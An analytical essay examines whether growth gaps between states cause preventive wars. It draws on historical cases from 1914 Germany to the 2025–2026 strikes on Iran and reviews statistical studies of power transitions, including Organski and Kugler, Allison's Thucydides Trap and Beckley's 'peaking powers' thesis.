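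Before the First World War, German generals said they feared that Germany's chances in a war would worsen with time. The historian Niall Ferguson gives two examples in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*. In May 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told his Austrian counterpart that waiting would reduce their chances, because Germany could not match Russia in manpower. A few weeks later he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. Moltke made both statements before the July crisis, so they weren't excuses for a decision already taken. Lambi writes in *Epilogue* that the army had advocated such a war since 1912. It thought the summer of 1914 was a good moment because it judged its artillery and rifles superior and the French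 army was still adjusting to a longer term of service.

The civilians were less consistent, though the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did speak of growth. The diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler, quotes him as saying in early July that the future belonged to Russia, which "grows and grows". Historians have argued for decades about whether Riezler rewrote parts of the diary after the war.

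Moltke feared what Russia's army and railways would become by 1917. A Russian programme due for completion by then was to add more than a third to the peacetime army, and in 1913 France had agreed to finance railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. If Russia's army had grown by a third over three years while Germany's stayed the same, Russia would have gained about 10 per cent a year on Germany, some forty times its relative gain in output. That rate exceeds the single-year threshold of 6.4 per cent from the earlier calculation, while the gap in economic growth is far below it.

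Lee's theory helps explain why the railways mattered so much. He distinguishes attrition, wearing down the enemy's main army, from manoeuvre, getting behind it for a quick victory. Germany planned to swing through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, which needed longer to mobilise. If Russia could mobilise nearly as fast as Germany, the plan would be useless. Germany therefore expected to lose its strategy as well as some of its relative strength. Such a plan also depends on secrecy, so a rising state may not know how dangerous its rival is and may offer too little to keep the peace. That could explain why nobody offered Germany enough to prevent the war.

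Historians have mostly argued about who deserves the blame for the First World War. In the 1960s, the German historian Fritz Fischer wrote that Germany bore the main responsibility because its leaders were trying to escape trouble at home and wanted to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917. Tooze, in *1914, the Urkatastrophe of the 20th century*, recalls that other historians attacked this account harshly, partly because it became tied to crude theories that Germany had developed abnormally.

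In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds much the same thinking among French and Russian leaders. He also thinks Fischer played down how far Germany was reacting to Russian moves. Dale Copeland replies that the similarity between the three powers is superficial. In his view, Germany wanted a continental war more than a local victory over Serbia, while France and Russia mobilised because they expected an attack within days, which would make their decisions pre-emptive rather than preventive.

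Stephen Schuker objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, so German leaders were acting on a hypothetical danger. Robert Jervis thinks their fears were not unreasonable. Schuker's objection is weaker if, as Fearon argues, Germany feared tougher Russian demands in the Balkans, not an invasion. Russia's support for Serbia gave Germany some reason to expect such demands.

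The war also had other causes. Austria-Hungary wanted to crush Serbia after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to its throne, and it had Germany's promise of support. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera stresses a widespread belief, shared by Moltke, that whoever attacked first would win. An article in Military Strategy Magazine disputes that fear of losing the arms race drove Germany, and traces the race to the great powers' strategies.

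Germany had an even better opportunity to attack Russia in 1905 than in 1914. Japan had just defeated Russia, and revolution had broken out in Russian cities, but the German government did not attack. Earlier German governments had also rejected army proposals for preventive war. The preventive motive was real in 1914, but it had existed for years without producing a war.

### Hitler and American industry

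The Nazi leaders worried about the United States for reasons that sound closer to a fear of growth. In *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the economic historian Adam Tooze argued that Hitler saw America's huge home market and its industry as a threat to any European state. Hitler concluded that Germany needed a continental territory of its own and would have to take it in the east. But Germany was not being outgrown when he planned the war. These are its output and Japan's as percentages of American output, from Angus Maddison's estimates:

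| Year | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 31 | 15 |
| 1933 | 39 | 24 |
| 1938 | 43 | 22 |
| 1941 | 37 | 19 |

Germany's economy gained on that of the United States during the Depression and again in the 1930s. So Hitler feared America's size and what it could do once it mobilised, rather than any faster American growth that he could observe.

Rearmament explains the timing of the war better. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943 to 1945, because its rivals were rearming and its weapons would become outdated. By 1939 shortages of steel and foreign currency were holding back German arms production, while Britain and France were spending more. Tooze thinks this gave Hitler a reason to attack Poland sooner. Hitler gained another reason in August 1939, when a pact with Stalin removed the risk that Britain, France and the Soviet Union would fight him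 together. Misenheimer quotes the analyst Alek Chance, who warned that treating the Second World War as a matter of differential growth ignores "other obviously significant factors". The most obvious is that Hitler wanted to conquer eastern Europe, as he had written in the 1920s, when Germany had only a small army.

France and Britain had a stronger case for preventive war than Germany did, but they didn't start one. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, describes how Germany took advantage of France's unwillingness to attack. German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, when the French army was still stronger, and Germany annexed the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. France was rapidly losing ground to Germany but chose to wait, and ended up fighting on much worse terms.

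### Japan and the United States, 1941

Whether the United States was outgrowing Japan depends on the starting year. From 1933 to 1941, the years Lee uses for his power shift, American output grew by 7.8 per cent a year and Japanese output by 5.1 per cent. But 1933 was the bottom of the American Depression. Starting from 1929, Japan grew by 4.3 per cent a year and the United States by 2.2 per cent. Lebow and Tompkins put Japan's output in 1941 at an eleventh of America's, while Maddison puts it at a fifth. Either figure makes it hard to treat Japan as a state that expected to overtake its rival, or as a leader about to lose its place.

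Japanese leaders did talk about decline, in ships and oil. In July 1940, a month after the fall of France, the US Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 per cent. Japan's fleet was then about to reach 70 per cent of the size of America's Atlantic and Pacific fleets combined. Japanese naval planners expected that figure to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. A fall from 70 to 30 per cent in three years means the American fleet would grow by about a third a year relative to Japan's. That is more than the 25 per cent that, in the earlier table, made war worthwhile for a moderately patient state if the war was not too costly.

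The loss of American oil left Japan less time to decide whether to go to war. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped. The navy had stocks for perhaps two years, and less if it had to fight. Its chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared going to war to operating on a gravely ill patient, who might die in surgery but would certainly decline without it.

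This is a preventive argument, and Japan's leaders made it in private before they decided on war. But the power shift came from an embargo and a shipbuilding programme, both of which were responses to what Japan had done. The Americans wanted Japan to leave China, where it had been fighting since 1937, and Japan could have had its oil back by withdrawing. Its leaders regarded withdrawal as a humiliation that would waste years of sacrifice, and the army in particular would not accept it.

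Japan also had a strong opportunistic motive. Germany had overrun the Netherlands and France in 1940 and was threatening Britain, so their colonies in south-east Asia were badly defended. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had the oil that Japan needed. Japanese planners believed that the United States would not let them take it, so Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering. Lebow and Tompkins add that the planners hoped the United States would then let Japan act freely in the Pacific. Few of the planners thought that Japan could win a long war.

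### The war the United States decided against, 1945 to 1955

After 1945 the United States faced a power shift larger and more predictable than anything Germany had feared in 1914. It alone had atomic bombs until the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1950 it had about 300 and the Soviet Union about five, and both sides knew that the Soviet number would rise. By 1955 the Soviet Union had about 200 and the United States more than 2,000. The American lead had grown in absolute terms, but 200 bombs were enough to destroy most big American cities if they could reach their targets.

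By Maddison's estimates, Soviet output was about 35 per cent of American output in 1950 and grew 1.7 percentage points a year faster over the following decade. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have needed about sixty years to catch up. The officials who discussed preventive war were mostly thinking of a much earlier date, when the Soviet nuclear stockpile would be large enough to devastate the United States.

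Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) found that discussion of preventive war against the Soviet Union was far more common in the US government than historians had realised. In April 1950 the planning document NSC 68 warned that the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs by 1954, but it considered and rejected a preventive war. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace", and the White House disavowed his remarks. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

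President Eisenhower also took the question seriously. The 1953 letter that Powell quotes went to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test. In it Eisenhower also wrote that, if the burden of the arms race became unbearable, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested provoking a war before the Soviet Union became too strong. But the national security policy that Eisenhower approved in January 1955 ruled out preventive war.

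The decision had several causes. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee concluded that the attack would not by itself force the Soviet government to surrender and would hardly slow an invasion of Western Europe. The Americans would have had to fight a long war on land with the small army left after demobilisation. In Lee's terms they had only an attrition strategy. He excluded cases after 1945 because nuclear weapons complicate his theory, but his reasoning applies quite well here.

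By the time the United States had enough bombs to expect to win a preventive war quickly, the Soviet Union could hit back. Eisenhower also asked what anyone would do with victory, since the winner would have to govern ruined territory from central Europe to the Pacific. Truman had called preventive war a weapon of dictators. Trachtenberg and other historians disagree about how much such moral objections mattered, which is hard to judge because practical objections nearly always accompanied them.

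Copeland's general theory makes this restraint harder to understand. As Lee summarises it, a declining state in a world of two great powers may attack even if it is only about equal to its rival, because no third power can take advantage of a long war. In 1950 the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argued that American leaders had already adopted a hard-line policy in 1945, before any clear Soviet aggression, because they expected Soviet power to grow. They surrounded the Soviet Union with bases and held back credit and atomic secrets. If he is right, they had a motive for preventive war but looked for ways to act on it short of war. Trachtenberg similarly thinks that fear of the shifting nuclear balance affected the government's willingness to risk a confrontation, even after it had rejected a deliberate attack.

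This case counts heavily against the idea that a large, foreseeable power shift is enough to produce a preventive war. American leaders expected the shift, said so in private, had overwhelming nuclear superiority for several years and still did not attack. But it is one case, and luck played a part, since someone less cautious than Truman or Eisenhower might have attacked.

### Attacks on weapons programmes

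States have been readier to attack when the threat was a specific weapon and the target was weaker. In September 1955 Egypt announced that it would buy a large quantity of Soviet-made arms through Czechoslovakia. Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula in October 1956, before the Egyptian army had learned to use most of the new weapons. Fuerst attributes the attack largely to the Egyptian government's refusal, for domestic reasons, to reassure Israel about its intentions. He argues more broadly that rising states can usually prevent such attacks by limiting their own gains or making promises that would be damaging to break. Britain and France also encouraged Israel to attack, because they wanted to retake the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalised in the summer of 1956.

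On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would have used it to make atomic bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would have spread radiation over Baghdad. Iraq's economy had grown quickly in the 1970s as the price of oil rose, and oil money paid for the reactor. But Israel attacked only the reactor, not Iraq's oil industry or army, and Iraq did not respond with war, partly because it was already fighting Iran.

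The attack may have made the problem worse. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq's nuclear effort had been hesitant before 1981 and that the bombing led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret programme. It was still running when the Gulf War of 1991 exposed it.

President George W. Bush justified the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 by arguing that the United States could not wait for the threat from Iraq's suspected weapons to become complete. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The United States had no growth gap to fear, since sanctions and two wars had wrecked Iraq's economy, which was less than 1 per cent of the size of America's. Debs and Monteiro stress the role of ambiguous evidence. Bush's government also wanted to replace a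 hostile dictator, and the attacks of September 2001 had made it much less willing to accept risks.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases and military commanders. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a bomb. On 22 June American bombers attacked three nuclear sites, including Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

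Iran was not outgrowing Israel in any way that would explain the attack. It has about nine times as many people, but its output at market exchange rates was smaller than Israel's, and sanctions had held back its growth for years. Israel's chances of success had recently improved because in 2024 it had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iranian air defences, and Syria's Iran-friendly government had fallen that December. The attack was therefore partly preventive, because Israel feared what Iran might build, and partly opportunistic, because Israel saw that attacking had become much less risky.

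The bombing did not settle the dispute, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection to theories of preventive war would lead us to expect. Iran stopped cooperating with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for the enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and lasted until a ceasefire in April. The campaign also targeted Iran's missile forces and government, and President Trump called on Iranians to overthrow the government.

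## What counts of cases and statistical tests show

Histories of single wars can show what leaders feared, but not whether a growth gap made war more likely. Political scientists have been testing that since about 1980, first with a handful of great powers and later with hundreds of thousands of observations. Their results conflict, partly because few studies measured growth gaps directly.

### Overtakings among the great powers

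A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler published the best-known early test in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by gross national product and studied the great powers they considered contenders to lead the international system. They split the time since the mid-nineteenth century into periods of about twenty years. For each pair of contenders in each period, they recorded whether the two were roughly equal in power, whether one overtook the other, and whether they went to war.

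| Relative power of the pair | Periods without war | Periods with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtook the other | 5 | 5 |

If overtaking made no difference, all five war periods would land in the bottom row about one time in sixty. But half of the overtakings passed without war, and the five war periods come from only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book by Steve Chan, Jack Levy agrees with Chan that the Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars are doubtful choices. Britain led the international order at the time and fought in neither. If each of those wars accounts for one of the five war periods, removing them leaves three war periods among eight overtakings and none among the ten other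 periods. That would happen by chance about one time in fifteen.

Organski and Kugler concluded that differences in growth cause these wars, since none broke out between equals when neither was overtaking the other. They also thought that a fast overtaking is more dangerous than a slow one, because both sides have less time to adjust. Their table can't be used to test this, because it puts states that overtake a rival in three years in the same row as states that take much longer. For example, a state with 85 per cent of its rival's output is in that row even if it grows just 1 percentage point a year faster, which is enough to overtake within twenty years.

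Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama repeated the test in 1988 with a different index of power, a longer period starting in 1816, and all the great powers instead of only the contenders. They still found that overtakings predicted war. Organski and Kugler's choice of contenders therefore didn't produce the result, and the wider finding suggests that the danger isn't limited to the leading state and its challenger.

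Researchers have not settled who attacks or when. As Levy recounts, Organski wrote in 1958 that the challenger strikes before it overtakes the leader. He and Kugler later concluded that it strikes afterwards, but a 2000 book by Ronald Tammen, Kugler, Organski and others again put the greater risk before the overtaking. A declining leader might also attack first, so a link between overtaking and war could come from preventive wars, opportunistic wars or both, and the count can't separate them.

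These tests also rarely include dissatisfaction, because researchers disagree about how to measure it, although Organski held that a rising state fights only if it is dissatisfied with the existing order. Researchers have tried the similarity of states' alliances and the interest rate a government pays on its debt. Without an agreed measure, a defender of the theory can explain any peaceful overtaking by saying that the rising state must have been satisfied.

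### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison's count is the most famous but the weakest as a test. His project at the Belfer Center found that 12 of 16 rivalries since 1500 between a rising power and a ruling one ended in war. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate of war could be anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent. Hanania writes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison concedes in his book that the set is too small for statistical conclusions.

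The cases also aren't a random sample. New York University researchers who re-examined the project note that it never formally defined a rising or a ruling power. It used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements among historians. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes a team still assembling measures of national power. In a 2019 commentary for RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, Chan pointed out that the list includes Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but not Prussia's challenge to Austria.

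Adding Prussia and Austria, which fought in 1866, would raise the count to 13 wars in 17 cases. Missing peaceful cases are a greater worry. Historians write far more about rivalries that ended in war than about those that didn't, so a list built from history books will tend to leave out the peaceful ones. Adding twelve peaceful cases to the original 16 would lower the war rate from 75 to 43 per cent. Selection bias is one of the main complaints in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan, 2021), along with poor measurement and vague causes.

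The coding of cases is also a problem. Allison's project treats the Crimean War of the 1850s as a war between a rising Russia and two ruling powers, Britain and France. But Doran's *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* treats Russia in 1852 as already well into its relative decline. If Doran is right, the case doesn't belong on Allison's list.

Few of the early cases have much to do with growth gaps. Charles of Spain alarmed France in 1519 by winning election as Holy Roman Emperor. The Ottoman sultan doubled his territory and tax base by conquering the Mamluk Empire. England's navy grew from 39 major ships to 80 between 1649 and 1651 through an arms programme. Among the first five cases, the project's summaries attribute only Sweden's rise to economic growth. Sweden's army tripled between 1590 and 1630, growing about 2.8 per cent a year, but Sweden joined a war that others had been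 fighting since 1618.

The count therefore shows only that great powers that felt threatened by a rival often fought in the centuries before 1945, not how dangerous a growth gap is. Neither of the two cases since then, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe after 1990, ended in war. Wan (2026), in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, thinks alliances are a more direct cause of these wars than shifts in power, which fits Sparta's worry about losing its ally Corinth.

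### Tests on pairs of countries

To get more cases, researchers turned to pairs of ordinary countries. Each observation is one pair in one year, such as Honduras and Nicaragua in 1929. This makes the samples very large, but it changes the question, because most of the conflicts are small clashes between neighbours.

For a bachelor's and master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Fogg (2009) assembled about 571,000 such observations from 1821 to 2001. He measured power with CINC, the six-part index described earlier, and counted any use of force as a war. By that definition, war occurred in 616 cases, or about 0.11 per cent. These include a clash between Chile and Nicaragua in 1976, which few historians would call a war.

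Fogg first looked at pairs of countries that were close in power and "relevant" to each other, meaning near or strong enough to matter. In the most closely matched and relevant group, force was used in 4.4 per cent of cases, forty times the average. But that average includes pairs like Nicaragua and Madagascar, which have nothing to fight about. Among the 1 per cent of pairs with the highest relevance, whatever their balance of power, the rate was about 5 per cent. Much of the forty-fold difference therefore probably comes from relevance.

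He then tested whether the speed of change mattered. For each pair, he calculated how much the gap between the two CINC scores had changed per year over the previous five years, in either direction. Comparing each pair with itself over time, he found that the yearly risk of force was about 6 percentage points higher at the largest change on record than at no change, or 8 points higher in a model that allowed a curved relationship. Few pairs come near the largest change. A more typical difference of one standard deviation adds about 0.2 points, which is still large next to an average risk of 0.11 per cent.

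But this measure captures size as well as speed. A great power's capabilities can change by one-hundredth of the world's total, but most countries are too small for that, however fast they grow. To remove the effect of size, Fogg also divided the change by the pair's average power, which comes closer to measuring a growth gap. The link then nearly vanished. Going from the fastest-closing gap on record to the fastest-widening one lowered the yearly risk by only 0.35 points, and a change of one standard deviation in the same direction lowered it by about 0.015 points. The result was barely distinguishable from chance despite half a million observations. Fogg took this as a reason to prefer the first measure, but the second is more relevant to whether growth gaps cause war.

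Fogg was more confident in the model than he should have been. He judged that it could help predict wars because its typical error was less than 6 percentage points. But by his own count, force was so rare that a forecaster who predicted peace every time would have a typical error of about 3 points.

Other studies also disagree about speed. Carole Alsharabati concluded in 1997 that slow transitions are more dangerous, because the two sides spend longer near equality and have more chances to fight. In a 1992 study of great powers, Woosang Kim and James Morrow found that the rate of the shift made no clear difference. A slow shift plausibly prolongs the danger, while a fast one plausibly makes the motive to fight more urgent, and these effects could easily cancel out.

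A worked example by Williams, in *Commitment Problems*, part of an online course text, comes closer to testing the theory of preventive war. It covers 1816 to 2010 and only pairs that could plausibly fight, because they are near each other or include a major power. The measure compares the two states' CINC scores, A and B, this year and next year:

k = (A this year × B next year) / (A next year × B this year)

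If k is above 1, Williams uses 1/k instead. The power shift is 1 − k. If A's score rises by 5 per cent and B's by 2 per cent, k is 1.02 divided by 1.05 and the shift is 0.029. The measure is therefore almost exactly the difference between the two sides' growth rates in military capability. Williams asks whether the shift over the coming year makes a militarised dispute, which can be as mild as a threat, more likely this year. The effect is statistically significant but, in Williams's judgement, negligible in practice.

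The average shift in this sample was 0.08 and the median 0.05. In the earlier bargaining model, two equal and fairly patient states could fight over a one-year gain of more than 6.4 per cent. Shifts of about that size are therefore common, but wars are rare. One reason is that many yearly jumps in CINC are temporary or errors in old statistics, and no government would start a war over them. Another is that most states probably expect to lose more from a war than from the shift.

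### Expected power instead of observed power

Williams's test assumes that governments correctly foresaw next year's figures. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson tried to improve on this in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) by building a statistical model that forecasts states' future power. They used the forecasts to estimate each state's chance of winning a later war against a given rival, then tested whether a rise in one state's expected chance of winning made the other more likely to start a war against it.

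They found that it did. This is the best statistical evidence for preventive war, because the forecast stands in for what leaders could expect at the time and the test checks whether the side that expects to lose ground is the one that attacks, which a link between overtaking and war would not show. But the finding concerns power in general, and a forecast of rising power may reflect an arms build-up as much as a growing economy. The finding also shows the direction of the effect but not its size, so the effect could be as small as Williams's. Leaders may also not expect what the model forecasts. In 1914 the German generals expected a much larger shift towards Russia than the two countries' growth rates would have suggested.

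Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose the size of the shift. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), people played a game in which a rising power makes an offer and a declining power accepts it or fights. The rising power's chance of winning then improves, and the two bargain again. People playing the declining power fought less often when the shift was smaller or when the rising power could commit itself to a future offer. Letting the players communicate or play repeatedly also reduced fighting. This is good evidence that people respond to the commitment problem roughly as the theory predicts. The experiment can't show how often real governments, which have far more at risk than a participant's payment, face a shift large enough to matter.

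### State development and a country's own growth

Many studies of country pairs have found that states of roughly equal power fight more often than unequal ones. Douglas Gibler argued in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) that this link is misleading. Neighbours that became states at about the same time and under similar conditions tend to be about equally strong, but they also tend to have unsettled borders and weak governments, which give them reasons to fight. When Gibler accounted for the conditions in which states developed, equality of power no longer explained conflict.

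This weakens studies that treat closeness in power as a sign of a dangerous transition, including part of Fogg's thesis. It does less damage to Bell and Johnson's argument, which is about expected change, because Gibler's is about how equal two states are. But the same objection could apply to change, since new states often grow or collapse quickly and also fight over borders.

Charles Boehmer looked at each country's own growth in *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict: 1875–1999* (2010). States that had grown faster over several years were more likely to take part in the most severe conflicts, but not more likely to start conflicts in general. Growth in military spending did not explain the pattern, which counts against the idea that states fight once they have saved enough to pay for a war. Boehmer thinks growth makes leaders more willing to stand up to challenges and to escalate.

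Growth could lead to war in a third way, besides fear of decline and easy conquest, because a fast-growing state may refuse to back down in a dispute that someone else started. But Boehmer measured each country's own growth, not the gap between its growth and a rival's.

### Beckley's peaking powers

Michael Beckley thinks most of this research focuses on the wrong moment, and that a rising state is most dangerous once its growth has slowed. In *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), he argues that a booming power can wait because it will be stronger later, while a power in steep decline has to cut back to stay solvent. A peaking power is still strong but expects its opportunities to shrink. Its people have got used to rapid progress and its rivals have become alarmed, so its leaders may decide to grab markets, resources or territory while they can.

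Beckley claims that wars can happen because a rising state sees that it will never overtake the leader. This is the logic of preventive war, applied to the challenger instead of the leader.

His selection rule, given in Beckley, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, has two parts. A great power must have grown by at least 3.5 per cent a year for a decade or more, and its average growth must then have fallen by at least half over the next decade. He finds nearly a dozen cases in the past 150 years, and says that none of these powers quietly accepted slower growth. These are some of them:

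| Country | Slowdown | Response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Late nineteenth century | High tariffs, a large navy, war with Spain, annexations |
| Russia | Around 1900 | 170,000 troops in Manchuria and Korea |
| Japan | Between the world wars | Conquest in East Asia |
| Germany | Between the world wars | Conquest in Europe |
| France | 1970s | 14,000 troops in former African colonies, a dozen interventions in two decades |
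| Japan | 1970s | Fivefold rise in foreign investment, new warships and aircraft |
| Russia | After 2008 | Pressure on its neighbours, annexation of Crimea |

Japan responded in the 1930s by invading China, but in the 1970s by buying mines, factories and property abroad and patrolling sea lanes farther from home. Beckley explains the difference by how open the world economy is and how closely the government is tied to big firms. A country that can trade freely has less reason to seize what it needs, and a government that owns or depends on big firms will want to protect them and find them markets abroad. Imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia all had state-dominated economies and faced closing markets, and he says all five turned to military coercion and conquest. The other cases were more mixed.

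That explanation is plausible, but it gives the slowdown a smaller role. If authoritarian states that are shut out of foreign markets tend to attack their neighbours, perhaps they would do so at any growth rate. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a slowdown from the effects of authoritarian rule and closed markets, especially since Germany and Japan suffered from the same Depression.

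### Would fast growers have expanded anyway?

A fair test would compare peaking powers with great powers that grew fast and did not slow down. If every peaking power expanded abroad, but so did 90 per cent of the fast growers that did not slow down, the slowdown would explain almost nothing. This is a serious possibility because Beckley's definition of expansion includes foreign investment, loans, tariffs and naval building as well as conquest, and most great powers have done at least one of these in most decades.

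The timing of some cases also fits Beckley's theory poorly. Beckley lists the Trans-Siberian railway among Russia's responses to its slowdown, but Russia began building it in 1891, as its industry was entering a boom. Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 does fit, since it came during a slump. But the Japanese economy grew quickly for most of the next ten years, and Japan launched its larger wars in 1937 and 1941. Germany had been growing fast for six years when it attacked Poland. A defender of Beckley could reply that the Japanese and German governments feared their booms would end without new resources. There is evidence of that fear in both cases, but it concerns steel and oil supplies, not a decade of slow growth.

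The 3.5 per cent threshold also means different things in different periods. On Maddison's figures, world output grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1870 and 1913 and by nearly 5 per cent between 1950 and 1973, so a country growing at 3.5 per cent was pulling ahead of the world in the first period and falling behind it in the second. In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley defined a rising power as one that grows and arms much faster than the global average. That definition is better for this purpose, but it could produce a different list of cases.

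A slowdown doesn't necessarily mean relative decline, either. By Beckley's figures, China's growth fell from 15 per cent in 2007 to 6 per cent in 2019. If the United States grows at 2 per cent, China is still catching up at that lower rate. Beckley would answer that many economists think China's true rate is about half the official one and that it will fall further. If so, the motive depends on what Chinese leaders expect. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* argues that they don't believe their best days are over and think American influence is waning. Asia Society's *The Delusion of Peak China* asks whether China's power is declining if its economy disappoints while its armed forces modernise and its diplomacy gains influence.

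Doran's power cycle theory, which he began developing in the 1960s, is related to Beckley's claim but predates it and gives more weight to relative power. A state's share of total power can stop rising even if its own growth rate never changes. Suppose one state grows 3 percentage points faster than the only other great power. Its share of their combined output rises slowly at first, then faster until the two are equal, then more slowly because the other state has less share left to lose. If a smaller third state is growing faster still, the first state's share will eventually peak and fall.

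Doran argues that governments tend to panic and overreact at four points in this cycle where the trend changes direction or speed. He says tests on past wars support him. Some critics doubt that any government could notice that its gains had begun to shrink slightly. Doran replies that leaders eventually find out their old expectations were wrong, and that this shock is what matters. In the two-state example, the change comes at equality, where Organski's followers also expect danger, so a war at that point would support both theories.

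Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) reviews Beckley's book with the historian Hal Brands, which relies heavily on Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. The reviewer objects that they picked one of many explanations for those wars and treated it as settled. Germany also fits the peaking rule poorly, because its economy grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1885 and 1913, below the 3.5 per cent threshold, and its growth rate did not halve before the war.

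Beckley's cases show that slower growth doesn't reliably make a great power less ambitious, so we can't assume that a growth gap stops being dangerous as soon as it shrinks. But they don't show that a slowdown makes war more likely than continued fast growth would.

### Few wars, poor measures and reversed causes

Wars between great powers are rare, even in large samples. Organski and Kugler studied four, and Allison found twelve in five centuries. Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War, if China in 1950 counts as one. Fogg's 571,000 observations add clashes between small neighbours but no more great-power wars. To apply the results to great powers, we have to assume that growth gaps affect nuclear powers in much the same way as they affect Uganda and Kenya. Each world war also appears many times in such data, because each pair of enemies counts separately,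 although the decisions of a few governments produced all of these conflicts.

The measures of power are also flawed. Fogg's method misses the 1962 war between China and India because CINC rates China as far stronger, thanks to its population and poor-quality iron. It also misses the Russo-Japanese War, partly because it counts the whole Russian army, although Japan had to fight only the part that could reach the Far East. Errors like these usually hide real effects, so a weak result doesn't prove that growth gaps are harmless.

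Reverse causation can instead make an effect appear where there is none. A state that expects a war will build up its army. Military spending and military personnel are two of the six parts of CINC, so if a government doubles both and nothing else changes, its score rises by about a third. If war follows, the data will show a large power shift before it, even if the two countries' economies grew at the same rate. Fogg acknowledges this and answers that such a shift would still help to predict war. That is true, but it would not show that the shift caused the war.

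War also changes growth once it begins. It sped up industry in the United States after 1941 and had wrecked Germany's by 1945. This can distort Williams's measure, which uses the following year's figures. If two countries start fighting in March and one has lost its steelworks by the next year, the measure shows a large coming shift in power at the start of the war, even though the war caused that shift.

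## Why many growth gaps have ended without war

Before Japan attacked the United States in 1941, it is hard even to say which of the two had been growing faster. After 1950 Japan's economy grew more than twice as fast as America's for a generation, and the two countries became allies. Other large growth gaps also stayed peaceful:

| Faster and slower grower | Period | Growth per year (per cent) | Growth gap (points) | Faster grower's output as a share of the other's (per cent) |
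|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain | 1870–1913 | 3.9 and 1.9 | 2.0 | From 98 to 230 |
| West Germany, Britain | 1950–1973 | 6.0 and 2.9 | 3.1 | From 62 to 121 |
| Japan, United States | 1950–1973 | About 9 and 3.9 | About 5 | From about 11 to about 35 |
| China, United States | 1980–2010 | 10.0 and about 3 | About 7 | From under 10 to over 75 (in 2013) |

The British, American and German figures come from Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001). The Chinese figures come from Zhang and Gou's *Demystifying China's Economic Growth*, which corrects for lower Chinese prices.

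Britain's record fits poorly with the view that growth gaps cause war. Between 1870 and 1913, Germany's economy grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster than Britain's and ended up about 6 per cent larger. The US economy grew 2 points a year faster than Britain's and ended up more than twice as large, yet Britain went to war with Germany and not with the United States.

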